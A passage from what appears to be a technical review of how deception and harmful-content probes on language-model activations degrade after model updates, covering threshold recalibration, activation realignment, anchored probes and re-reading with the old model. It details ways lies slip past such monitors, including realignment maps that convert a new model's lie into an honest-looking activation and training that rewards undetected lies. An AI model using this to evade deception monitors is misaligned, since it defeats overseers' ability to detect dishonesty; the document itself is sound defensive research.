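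Pooling can also set the threshold too high. Suppose every response has 100 tokens, the responses' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 1, and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over a response's tokens removes most of the noise, so the correct threshold is about 2.4. The pooled threshold is about 5.2, because individual token scores vary much more than response averages. If deceptive responses have a mean score of 3, recall is about 73% at the correct threshold and 2% at the pooled one.

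Any other step between the model and the score also has to be the same when setting the threshold and when running the monitor. Cooney and colleagues used one probe on answers to a question about lying, so they also asked that question after each ordinary response when they set the threshold. Their version of the original probe excludes reasoning tokens from its average. If an update adds visible reasoning to a model that had none, the operator has to exclude that reasoning both when setting the threshold and when running the monitor.

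### What labelled lies add

To estimate recall at the new threshold, the operator scores verified lies and counts how many reach T. If the probe catches a share p̂ of m lies, a standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/2m ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96.

The table shows how the range narrows when the probe catches 90% of the lies:

| Lies caught | 95% range for recall |
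|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87–92% |

Fifty lies are enough to reveal a severe failure, and reviewing them takes roughly two hours if they are short. If recall drops from 75% to 37%, as in the worked example where the deceptive mean falls, the probe would catch about 38 of 50 lies before the update and 19 after it. The 95% confidence intervals for recall, 63–86% and 26–52%, do not overlap. Detecting smaller drops takes more examples. The operator needs about 200 lies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%.

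The ranges apply only to the kinds of lie in the sample. Fifty lies split evenly among five kinds leave ten of each, too few to tell a recall of 60% from one of 98%. Labelled sets of 47 to 99 harmful prompts exposed Shire and Kim's attacks on single categories, but they measured the lost recall to within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases.

The operator should set the threshold using the honest examples before scoring the lies. Choosing the threshold that catches the most lies in a small sample, then reporting recall on the same sample, would make the probe look better than it is.

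### Turning scores into probabilities

Labelled lies and honest responses also allow the operator to rescale the scores into probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept c, so that

P(deceptive | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + c)).

The expression as + c is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the response is deceptive and the chance that it is honest. Fitting sets the slope a and intercept c to the values that make the observed labels most likely. If the update has moved all scores by the same amount, it is enough to keep the old slope and refit only the intercept.

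In the worked example, with equal numbers of lies and honest responses, the correct log-odds before the update are L = 3s − 4.5. The table shows the correction that each kind of update requires:

| Effect of the update | Correct log-odds for the new score s | As a correction to the old formula L | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3s − 4.5 | L | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.8 | 3s − 6.9 | L − 2.4 | 0.983 |
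| All scores grow by half | 2s − 4.5 | ⅔L − 1.5 | 0.983 |
| The deceptive mean falls from 3 to 2 | 2s − 2 | ⅔L + 1 | 0.921 |

A new intercept alone can correct only the 0.8 rise in scores. When all scores grow by half or the deceptive mean falls, the slope has to fall by a third. Because the slope falls equally in both cases, AUROC is needed to tell whether the probe has become worse at separating lies from honest responses.

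Neither kind of rescaling changes AUROC if the slope is positive, because the responses stay in the same order. If the fitted slope is negative, the new model's honest responses tend to score higher than its lies. Rescaling would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.1, for example, into 0.9, but it would also misrank any kind of lie that the probe still ranked correctly.

For a monitor with one threshold, rescaling has no advantage over moving T. Flagging a response when as + c reaches some value t is the same as flagging it when s reaches (t − c)/a. Probabilities are more useful when the operator wants to combine the probe with other monitors or weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed lie.

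Small samples can make the slope unreliable. If every lie in the sample scores above every honest response, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at a single score. This can easily happen with an accurate probe and ten examples of each kind. The operator can penalise steep slopes, or fix the slope and refit only the intercept.

An operator who only wants scores to keep the same meaning across versions does not need examples of lies. Berlin's method uses only harmless examples from the new release to map each raw score to the false-positive rate it would give as a threshold. On the resulting scale, 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. A system can then raise an alert at 0.3 and block a response at 0.5, and keep those thresholds after an update.

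Berlin tested the mapping on a credit card fraud detector, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the mapping and 139,315 to check it. The false-positive rate was 1.023% for a 1% target and 0.1005% for a 0.1% target. At the 0.01% target, only 13 legitimate transactions reached the threshold, so the rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used a single version of the detector, so it measures sampling error but not how accurate the scale remains after an update. Berlin also points out that a detector can have a perfectly calibrated false-positive rate and still catch almost nothing.

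### When the model lies more or less often

An update can change what a flag means even if the false-positive rate and recall stay the same. The share of flagged responses that are really deceptive, called precision, also depends on π, the share of all responses that are deceptive:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

For a probe with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 100,000 responses would produce these flags:

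| Deceptive responses | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,750 | 950 | 80% |
| 1% | 750 | 990 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 75 | 999 | 7% |

If an update reduces lying from 1% of responses to 0.1%, the share of flagged responses that are lies will fall from almost half to about one in 14, even though the probe works as well as before.

Probabilities from Platt scaling have the same problem, because they reflect the share of lies in the examples used to fit them. To adjust them, the operator adds

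log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

to the log-odds, where π is the share of lies in the fitting examples and π′ is the share in live traffic. If half of the fitting examples are lies but only 1% of live responses are, a response with a fitted probability of 90% has only an 8% chance of being deceptive. Shire and Kim cite Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, for this kind of adjustment.

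The operator rarely knows π′ but can estimate it from the share of live responses that the probe flags, F:

π′ = (F − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, develop this approach for classifiers in general. It assumes that the share of each class has changed but the distribution of scores within each class has not. A model update usually breaks that assumption, so the operator has to measure the probe's recall and false-positive rate on the new version before applying the correction.

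Even then, the estimate can be very imprecise when lies are rare. Suppose the probe flags 1.74% of responses and has a recall of 75%. If its false-positive rate is exactly 1%, the estimated share of lies is 1%. But a threshold set from 1,000 honest examples could have an actual false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, and the estimate then ranges from 1.7% down to 0.05%. Reviewing a random sample of responses by hand may be a better way to learn how often the new version lies.

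### Resetting from unlabelled traffic

An operator without a set of honest examples might try to reset the threshold from live traffic. Shire and Kim tested quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. If the old threshold was the 17th-highest of 1,000 scores before the update, the new threshold is the 17th-highest of 1,000 scores after it.

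This worked for the harmful-prompt probes when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, giving a false-positive rate 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times the target. Recall fell to 20.5–22.9% for the seven pairs of models tested on Aegis 2.0 and to about 32% for the two tested on WildGuardMix. When the harmful share rose to 25%, recall was only 4–7%.

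Keeping the flag rate constant fails when harmful prompts increase, because the extra prompts use up a fixed number of flags. If the monitor always flags a share F of traffic and a share π of responses is deceptive, recall can't exceed F/π. In the worked example, 1% of responses are deceptive and F is 1.74%. If the deceptive share rises to 5%, keeping F constant raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.41 and cuts recall from 75% to 34%. If it rises to 25%, recall can't exceed 7%, however good the probe is.

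For a deception probe, quantile transfer would therefore hide an update that made the model lie more often, which is one of the changes most important for a monitor to detect. If the traffic-based threshold is clearly higher than one set from honest examples, the new traffic contains more high-scoring responses than before. The operator can then review a sample of responses that score between the two thresholds to see whether they are lies or honest answers to harder questions.

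## Correcting activations without labels

When an update changes how a frozen probe ranks responses, the operator can sometimes restore the ranking by correcting the new model's activations before applying the probe. This requires no labelled responses. Changing the threshold can't restore the ranking. The corrections range from one number per feature to a map with millions of entries. The main tests used probes for harmful requests, personal data or simple facts about a text, rather than deception.

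### Five ways to correct an activation

Let h be an activation from the new model, and let M_j and D_j be the mean and standard deviation of feature j when the new model processes a set of reference texts. The probe already stores the old values, m_j and d_j. Each method turns h into a corrected activation h̃, which the probe scores with its old weights, statistics and threshold.

Re-centring moves every feature's mean back to its old value:

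h̃_j = m_j + (h_j − M_j).

Restandardisation also corrects the spread:

h̃_j = m_j + (h_j − M_j) · d_j / D_j.

Neither method needs the old model, because the probe stores the old activation statistics. But the operator has to compute the new ones the same way. The usual deception probe takes its statistics from single tokens. Averages over whole responses vary less, so mixing the two would give the wrong spread.

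CORAL (correlation alignment) also corrects how the features vary together:

h̃ = R + C_old^(1/2) C_new^(−1/2) (h − M).

R is the old model's mean activation over the reference texts. C_old and C_new are the two models' covariance matrices, which contain the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by C_new^(−1/2) removes the new model's variances and correlations, and multiplying by C_old^(1/2) applies the old model's. The operator can save R and C_old before the update, so CORAL doesn't need the old weights afterward, and the two models don't have to run on the same texts.

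Matching the covariances does not guarantee that the signal is in the direction the probe uses. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and the first distinguishes honest from deceptive responses. If an update swaps the features, the variances become 1 and 4, and CORAL doubles the first feature and halves the second. The variances now match the old ones exactly, but the signal is in the second feature and the probe still uses the first.

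Finding such a swap takes pairs of activations, g_i from the old model and h_i from the new one, for the same text i. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings the two sets closest together:

h̃ = R + Q(h − M), where Q minimises Σ ‖(g_i − R) − Q(h_i − M)‖².

To find Q, the operator adds up the products (g_i − R)(h_i − M)ᵀ over all texts, factors the resulting matrix as U S Vᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and sets Q = U Vᵀ. The map preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't undo any stretching. Ridge regression can, because it allows any matrix A but penalises large entries:

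h̃ = R + A(h − M), where A minimises Σ ‖(g_i − R) − A(h_i − M)‖² + λ‖A‖².

The table compares the five methods for a model with a width of 4,096:

| Method | Numbers to estimate | Needed from the old model | Same texts through both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-centring | 4,096 | Means stored in the probe | No |
| Restandardisation | 8,192 | Means and spreads stored in the probe | No |
| CORAL | 8.4 million | Mean and covariance matrix | No |
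| Procrustes | 8.4 million | One activation per text | Yes |
| Ridge | 16.8 million | One activation per text | Yes |

For the last two, the operator has to keep the old weights or save the old activations before the update.

The count for ridge regression overstates the difficulty, because the probe uses only one weighted sum of the features. With a fixed λ, mapping the new activations and then applying the old probe gives the same score as a ridge regression that predicts the old probe's scores directly from the new activations. Ridge realignment therefore amounts to training a new probe on the old probe's scores instead of labels, so the new probe also learns the old one's mistakes.

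### Restandardisation and the mix of reference texts

Shire and Kim tested restandardisation on probes for harmful prompts, keeping the old threshold. They first used each probe's training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, as the reference. In the nine main results from the first phase of their study, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its 1% target.

The results were much worse with a reference that resembled live traffic, in which 1% of 1,000 prompts were harmful. The false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and 22 and 24 times the target in the two WildGuardMix results. A reference of only harmless prompts overshot the target in the same way. In eight of the nine results, both references were worse than no repair.

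The reason is that the stored mean and spread describe a half-and-half mix. Suppose that a deception probe reads a single feature, with a mean of 0 for honest responses and 3 for deceptive ones and a standard deviation of 1 for both. In a balanced training set, the overall mean is 1.5 and the overall spread is 1.8. Let the probe's weight and constant make the score equal to the feature, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives the same rates as in the earlier worked example. The table shows what happens if the update changes nothing but the operator restandardises anyway:

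| Deceptive share of the reference | Mean | Spread | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.80 | 1% | 75% |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 31% | 99% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 32% | 99% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.56 | 0.1% | 45% |

When traffic is mostly honest, the correction treats the average honest response as halfway between honest and deceptive, which raises its score from 0 to about 1.45. The wrong mean alone would raise the false-positive rate to 20%, and the wrong spread accounts for the rest of the increase. A reference with too many lies causes the opposite error and lowers recall. AUROC stays at 0.983 in every row, so checking the ranking would not reveal the mistake.

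If a deception probe was trained on instructed pairs, its training transcripts are a suitable reference because half are honest and half are deceptive. The operator can run them through the new model and recompute the statistics without generating or labelling any new transcripts.

If only ordinary chat is available, the operator could run it through both models and subtract the difference between their means, M_j − R_j, from each feature. The mix of honest and deceptive responses then doesn't affect the correction, provided that the update moved both kinds by the same amount. Resetting the threshold after restandardising would also correct the false-positive rate.

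Most of the benefit of restandardising activations seems to come from correcting their means. Across Shire and Kim's seven pairs of models on Aegis 2.0, re-centring alone achieved 76% of the improvement from restandardisation (95% interval 64–91%). This figure applies only to the pairs taken together, because in five of the seven the improvement was too uncertain to estimate re-centring's share.

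Shire and Kim also describe *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, an anonymous submission made public in October 2026. The update in that study was compression, which reduced the share of harmful prompts that a probe caught at its old threshold. Re-centring on the compressed model's mean activations reversed most of that drop at the main layers tested.

Means and spreads are also harder to tamper with than a threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker had to replace 10–25% of the traffic used for restandardisation to cut recall by ten percentage points. Replacing 0.5–1% of the stored prompts had the same effect on a threshold reset.

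### Duan's repair ladder

Duan tested realignment as one of five options, ordered from least to most effort: leaving the probe alone, realigning the activations without labels, recalibrating the scores, fitting a small classifier on a few labels, and retraining the probe on a full labelled set. For each stale probe, Duan recorded the first option that either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

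The test covered 216 combinations of probe and update, 54 for each of the four monitors. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment met the success rule in all of the other 111:

| Probe | Stale cells, all repaired | AUROC before the update | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 of 54 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmful requests | 27 of 54 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
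| High-stakes situations | 24 of 54 | – | – |
| Refusals | 9 of 54 | – | – |

Realignment helped the personal-data probes most. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC across the three updates tested, and realignment recovered 92–102% of that loss.

Two controls suggest that the map captures a real correspondence between the models. In one, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation. In the other, Duan fitted the map to shuffled pairs, which matched the activation for one text with the activation for another. Under both controls, the probes performed much worse than with no repair. Duan also used separate texts for fitting and testing.

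The success rule is lenient. A probe that fell from 0.855 to 0.69 and then rose to 0.701 would count as repaired, although it had recovered only 7% of what it lost. The averages for personal data and harmful requests are far better than that, so the leniency matters less for them than for the others.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the more demanding repairs. Duan recorded only the least demanding repair that worked, and since realignment always worked, no later step could be chosen. Duan acknowledges this, describing the later steps as validated only as code. Score recalibration could hardly have been chosen anyway, because it doesn't change AUROC unless it reverses the scores. The finding that no probe needed recalibration therefore results largely from measuring success by AUROC, and it doesn't show whether the old thresholds still worked.

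### Realigned probes at the old threshold

Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate of a realigned probe at its old threshold, which Duan had not done. Because Duan does not say how the map was fitted, they tried both ridge regression and Procrustes. They tested each method on three groups of nine updates: the two phases of their main study, and their LoRA fine-tunes of one Mistral model.

AUROC remained acceptable by Duan's criteria in every case, as it had without any repair, so there was no lost ranking to restore. The false-positive rate was a different matter. The table shows how many of the nine updates in each group left it more than a factor of 1.5 from its target, when Shire and Kim fitted the maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts:

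| Group | No repair | Procrustes | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly base to instruction-tuned models | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Second phase, newer releases and post-training steps | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | – | 3 | 9 |

The "no repair" column comes from the paper's main results, which compare the rate after each update with the rate before it. In the second phase, six of the nine probes had stayed close to their target without repair, and ridge realignment pushed all six away from it. Realigning every probe as a precaution would therefore have damaged thresholds that still worked.

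One possible cause is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the new activations account for 72% of the variance in the old scores, the predicted scores have about 85% of the old spread. In the worked example, shrinking every score by 15% towards the honest mean lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.3% and recall from 75% to 60%, while AUROC stays the same. Procrustes preserves lengths, so it should shrink the scores less.

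Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Their prediction of how far each map would shrink the spread of the scores was wrong. They also predicted that Procrustes would give a more accurate false-positive rate than ridge in at least five of seven pairs, and this was correct in an early run. In later comparisons, with maps fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts, Procrustes did better in six of seven pairs for lightly regularised probes but in only two of seven for the probes used in the main results. The better map therefore seems to depend on the probe.

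The same tests included CORAL, which Shire and Kim had predicted would come close to restandardisation in at least five of seven pairs. The results did not support this prediction. They do not recommend any of the maps for restoring the false-positive rate. An operator who realigns a probe has to measure that rate again and probably reset the threshold.

Realignment was hard to sabotage. Shire and Kim planted high-scoring harmful prompts among the texts used to fit the maps, making up as much as 1% of them. This changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, all with ridge regression in the second phase.

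### Rotation, stretching and the number of pairs

If updates only rotated the activation space, Procrustes would be enough. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much a rotation can recover. The experiment used small eight-layer transformers of width 256, trained from scratch on short stories built from a template. Each story had a name, a place, an object and other details drawn from fixed lists, so Dingeto knew exactly what a probe should find. The probes read these details rather than deception.

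Probes fitted to an earlier checkpoint fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three training runs. Probes moved between separately trained models did no better in any of the six pairs tested. A linear map with a constant term, fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations, restored normal performance in all nine cases.

Dingeto then restricted the map to see how much flexibility it needed:

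| Map from new to old activations | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 or rank 4 | Almost none |
| Rotation only (Procrustes) | About half |
| Non-orthogonal change of rank 16–64 | Nearly all |

A rank-16 change can stretch, shrink or shear the space along at most 16 independent directions. The drift was therefore more than a rotation, but correcting it did not require a different adjustment in all 256 dimensions.

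Only one of the three cases Dingeto examined this way was an update to an existing model. The other two compared separately trained models, which should differ more. It is also unclear how the required rank grows with model width. If it stays at 16–64, a much larger model needs a relatively small correction, but if it grows in proportion to width, a model with a width of 4,096 needs a rank of about 256 to 1,024.

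The amount of data may help explain why this map worked so well when Shire and Kim's ridge maps did not. Dingeto had about 27 pairs per feature, while Shire and Kim had 1,000 pairs for up to 4,096 features, or about one pair for every four features. After centring, 1,000 prompts span at most 999 directions, so they leave most of a 4,096-dimensional map undetermined. Matching Dingeto's ratio at that width would take about 112,000 pairs. The two experiments also measured different things, and a map can restore a probe's accuracy while still shrinking its scores.

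Pairs could accumulate quickly for a deception probe that scores individual tokens, because a 100-token response supplies 100 of them. But tokens from one response resemble each other, so 112,000 pairs from 1,120 such responses would carry less information than 112,000 pairs from separate texts.

### When realignment falls short of retraining

*Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous submission made public in October 2026, compares realigned probes with probes refitted on labelled data. Shire and Kim, who summarise it, do not say what the probes detect. The experiment follows OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. It compares the frozen probe with a refitted one at each stage by AUROC and by recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

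Most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes appears after supervised training. Realigning activations without labels closes much of this gap, but it sometimes stops improving before it matches the refitted probe, and sometimes does worse than the frozen probe. Duan's perfect record therefore does not generalize. The map used for realignment always adds some error, so it can do harm when the update has hardly affected the probe. In Shire and Kim's second phase, for example, ridge regression made the thresholds worse.

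Realignment also can't recover information that the new model no longer represents. Dingeto produced this failure by training a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions of themselves. The model predicted text as well as before, but even newly fitted probes could no longer read some story details, so no map back to the old activations could have recovered them.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect on information that earlier training had made artificially easy to read. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra objective that kept certain words in the recent text readable from its activations. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without that objective, the AUROC of newly fitted probes for those words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84. After 2,000 steps it was about 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model never trained with the extra objective. An operator can test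 for this kind of loss by fitting a new probe on labelled data, which shows roughly how much a realigned linear probe could recover.

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every possible update. It studies probes that predict the errors of models that process images and text.

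Suppose that half of all responses are deceptive, and that an update swaps the score distributions of honest and deceptive responses. The overall score distribution stays the same, so no method that uses only that distribution can detect the swap. Running the same texts through both models would reveal it, because texts that used to score high would now score low. But this comparison helps only if both models interpret each text the same way.

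### Reading the same transcript with both models

Pairing activations is straightforward for a probe on prompts, since both models can process the same prompt. A deception probe is applied to responses, and the two models would usually answer the same prompt differently. To get a pair, the operator has to run one transcript through both models, so at least one of them processes a response it didn't write and might never have written.

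The map therefore learns how the two models' activations correspond when both read the same text, which is not direct evidence of how they correspond when each model writes its own lies. The two may be closely related, since the usual deception probe also learns from responses the model did not write, but no result so far shows that such a map carries over to lies the new model writes itself.

If an update changes what the model knows, realignment could train the map to hide a lie. Suppose the update has taught the model the answer to the hazardous question in the earlier example, where the reply was "I do not know the answer." That reply was honest from the old model but is a lie from the new one, and the new model's activation may reflect that it knows the answer. If the transcript is among the pairs, the map learns to convert this activation into the old model's honest one, and the frozen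 probe gives the lie a low score. A few such pairs among thousands would have little effect, but an update that teaches the model a whole subject could produce many.

The choice of transcripts also affects how much of the deception signal gets through a ridge map. Take a direction that the update has left unchanged and that varies independently of the others. Ridge regression multiplies any difference along it by

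v / (v + λ),

where v is the variance of the reference texts along that direction and λ is the penalty on the same scale. If ordinary chat hardly varies between honest and deceptive, v might be 0.1. With λ also at 0.1, the map halves the difference. In the worked example, halving the gap between honest and deceptive scores without changing their spread would cut recall from 75% to 20% at the old threshold. Adding transcripts of lies to the reference could raise v to 1, and the map would then keep 91% of the difference. The operator does not have to label the transcripts, but some of them need to contain lies.

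It therefore makes sense to combine ordinary chat transcripts, the examples used to train the probe, and responses that the new model wrote under pressure. The responses matter because the probe will run on the new model's output once it is back in use. The old model can process them too, even though it might have answered differently.

Each model should receive the transcript in its usual chat format, so that the map also corrects for changes in the surrounding text. If the tokeniser has changed, individual tokens may no longer correspond, but the operator can still pair the average activations over each response. Testing the realigned probe on 50 verified lies from the new model would reveal a severe failure, including one caused by texts that the two models interpret differently.

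## Reading a new model through shared anchors or through the old model

When an update changes a model's width, there are two alternatives to retraining or a learned map, and neither requires fitting anything to the new model's coordinates. The operator can describe each response by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, or keep the old model and run the new model's responses through it. Both methods also work when the width stays the same. The main test of the first method did not cover deception, and the second can't detect a lie that depends on something only the new model knows.

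### How anchored representations work

The fixed examples are called anchors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research run the same anchors through every model and measure the angle between each response x and each anchor a_i:

r_i(x) = arccos[ g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) ].

Here g(x) contains the activations from all layers, joined end to end. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, g(x) has 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only one angle per anchor. A model with a different width or depth produces the same number of angles in the same order, so the same probe can score it. Because the layers are joined, the operator also doesn't have to work out which layer of the new model corresponds to the old probe's layer.

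Suppose that the old model has two features and the new one has three, and that the operator uses three anchors:

| Example | Old model | New model | Angle to the response in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to be scored | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.87) | – |
| Anchor 1, a lie | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 30° |
| Anchor 2, an honest answer | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 60° |
| Anchor 3, a chat reply | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | 15° |

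If the probe's score is the angle to the honest answer minus the angle to the lie, the response scores 30 in both models. An ordinary probe with two weights could not have used the new model's three features. A real anchored probe learns a weight for every angle from labelled examples, but the anchors need no labels.

Angles stay the same if an update rotates the activation space or multiplies every activation by the same number. They change if it adds the same amount to every activation. If the new model adds 1 to the first feature of the response and of all three anchors, the angles shrink to about 21°, 41° and 11°, and the score falls to 20. Scores for other responses in this example also shrink by about a third, so the ranking stays the same, but the operator still has to lower the threshold.

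An existing deception probe can't be used this way, because it has weights for features rather than angles. The operator has to train an anchored probe on labelled responses from the old model, then run the anchors through the new model. For probes on responses, Bakker and Louizos calculate the angles for each token and then average them. Averaging the activations first would give different angles.

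### Transfer between models

Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others. The probes predicted which answer a model would choose in a multiple-choice quiz, which answer was correct, whether a response was unsafe, and whether a maths solution would turn out to be right. None of these tasks is deception detection, but the test on unsafe responses is the closest in form because the probe reads a response that the new model wrote. The labels for that test came from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

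They measured how much of a probe's advantage over chance survived the move:

(AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5).

Both probes in this ratio are anchored. The widely quotable result, that transfer keeps at least 85% of the advantage on average, depends on having several source models. For each new model, the researchers picked the source probe that worked best on the other source models. An operator with a single old version has no such choice, so the average over all source probes is a better guide:

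| Task | AUROC, trained on the new model | AUROC, average transferred probe | Advantage kept, average probe | Advantage kept, selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.990 | 98% | 99% |
| Correct answer | 0.937 | 0.887 | 89% | 91% |
| Unsafe response | 0.912 | 0.814 | 76% | 85% |
| Correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% | 88% |

Most of these transfers are between models from different families, so they may be harder than transferring between two versions of one model. But probes for unsafe responses did only slightly better within a family (0.849) than between families (0.808).

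Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so ordinary probes could also be moved between them and compared with anchored probes. On the quiz tasks, ordinary probes had an average AUROC of 0.480 and anchored probes had 0.940. For unsafe responses, ordinary probes were again near chance, while anchored probes reached 0.824 to 0.895 in three of the four tests. In the fourth, a Mistral probe applied to Llama's responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, reached only 0.429.

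The weakest quiz result was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Probes for picking the correct answer from two options had an AUROC of 0.891 when trained on the model they scored, but only 0.731 when transferred from the best source model. Most of the loss came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Probes from other models averaged 0.464 on it, although its own probe still worked well, which shows that the information was present in the model.

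Across all the quizzes, transfer worked better on models that answered more questions correctly. Within the Llama family, it also worked better on larger models. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, whose own probe reached 0.960. In the other direction, the AUROC was 0.505. An update that makes a model more capable may therefore suit this method better than a move to a smaller model.

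Transfer to newer models from outside the original group gave mixed results. For unsafe responses on Toxic-chat, a dataset of real user conversations, a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.896 for a probe trained on that model. The corresponding figures were 0.726 and 0.869 on Gemma-3-12B, and 0.669 and 0.731 on GPT-OSS-20B. For maths, transfer to GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance at 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Bakker and Louizos found no measure of similarity between models that reliably predicted such failures without labels. An operator would need verified lies from the new model to know whether a deception probe had transferred.

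Recall fell more than AUROC. At a 10% false-positive rate, the average transferred probe caught 55.4% of unsafe responses on BeaverTails and 47.7% on Toxic-chat, compared with 82.0% and 65.9% for probes trained on the new model. On the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, recall after transfer was 37.4%. These figures use a threshold set to give exactly 10% false positives on the new model's scores, so they don't show how the old threshold would have performed.

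Deception monitors usually need a false-positive rate much lower than 10%. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the transferred probe's AUROC of 0.816 on Toxic-chat implies 50% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, close to the measured figure. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same calculation gives about 15% recall for the transferred probe, compared with 24% for a probe trained on the new model.

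The choice of anchors also matters. When the model and the dataset changed together, AUROC for unsafe responses was 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but 0.651 in the other direction. BeaverTails prompts are more uniform than real conversations, and the Toxic-chat responses lay further from the nearest anchor. Taking half the anchors from each dataset narrowed the gap but did not raise the average AUROC. Using more anchors didn't consistently help either. For a deception probe, it would make sense to include honest and deceptive responses from each situation the monitor covers, but these experiments did not test such a set.

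### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment on ageing probes. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC across the LoRA and QLoRA updates:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
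| Ordinary, one layer | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.048 to −0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.065 to −0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.001 to −0.012 |
| Anchored, six layers joined, anchors run through the new model | −0.032 to −0.065 | −0.002 to −0.015 |

Joining six layers clearly helped, but the anchors' contribution is less certain. On the larger model, an anchored probe on one layer lost more than an ordinary one in most settings. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers, so some of the benefit may come from using more layers.

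The method in the third row also takes a shortcut by comparing the updated model's activations with anchor activations saved from the old model, which is possible only if the width and the number of layers stay the same. When they change, the operator has to run the anchors through the new model, as in the last row. That made little difference on the larger model, but on the smaller one the loss grew from about 0.035 to about 0.06 after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

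These results are all changes in AUROC, so they don't show whether the old threshold still gave the intended false-positive rate. One transfer experiment suggests it might not have. With a small neural network as the probe, using the old model's feature means and spreads gave an average AUROC of 0.577 on BeaverTails, while re-estimating them from the new model's anchors gave about 0.765. The angles had evidently shifted or changed scale between models. Re-estimating the statistics hardly changed the AUROC of linear probes, but their thresholds may still have been wrong.

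### The old model as a reader

The other method leaves the probe and its model unchanged. The new model answers the user, and the operator then runs the whole conversation through the old model as if the old model had written the reply. The old probe scores the old model's activations. Its weights, feature statistics and layer remain valid, and the new model can have any architecture or tokeniser, because only text passes between the models.

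*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, scores a model's replies after preference training with the original model and the original deception probe. The probe reads the middle layer at the last token of the reply. During training, a simulated careful labeller judges the replies that the probe flags, and a simulated careless one judges the rest. The careless labeller prefers a lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so training can reward lies that the probe misses.

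The share of replies that were deceptive but unflagged was the same, within error, with a probe retrained on the updated model's activations. This held for both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models at every probe threshold compared, with three training runs for each.

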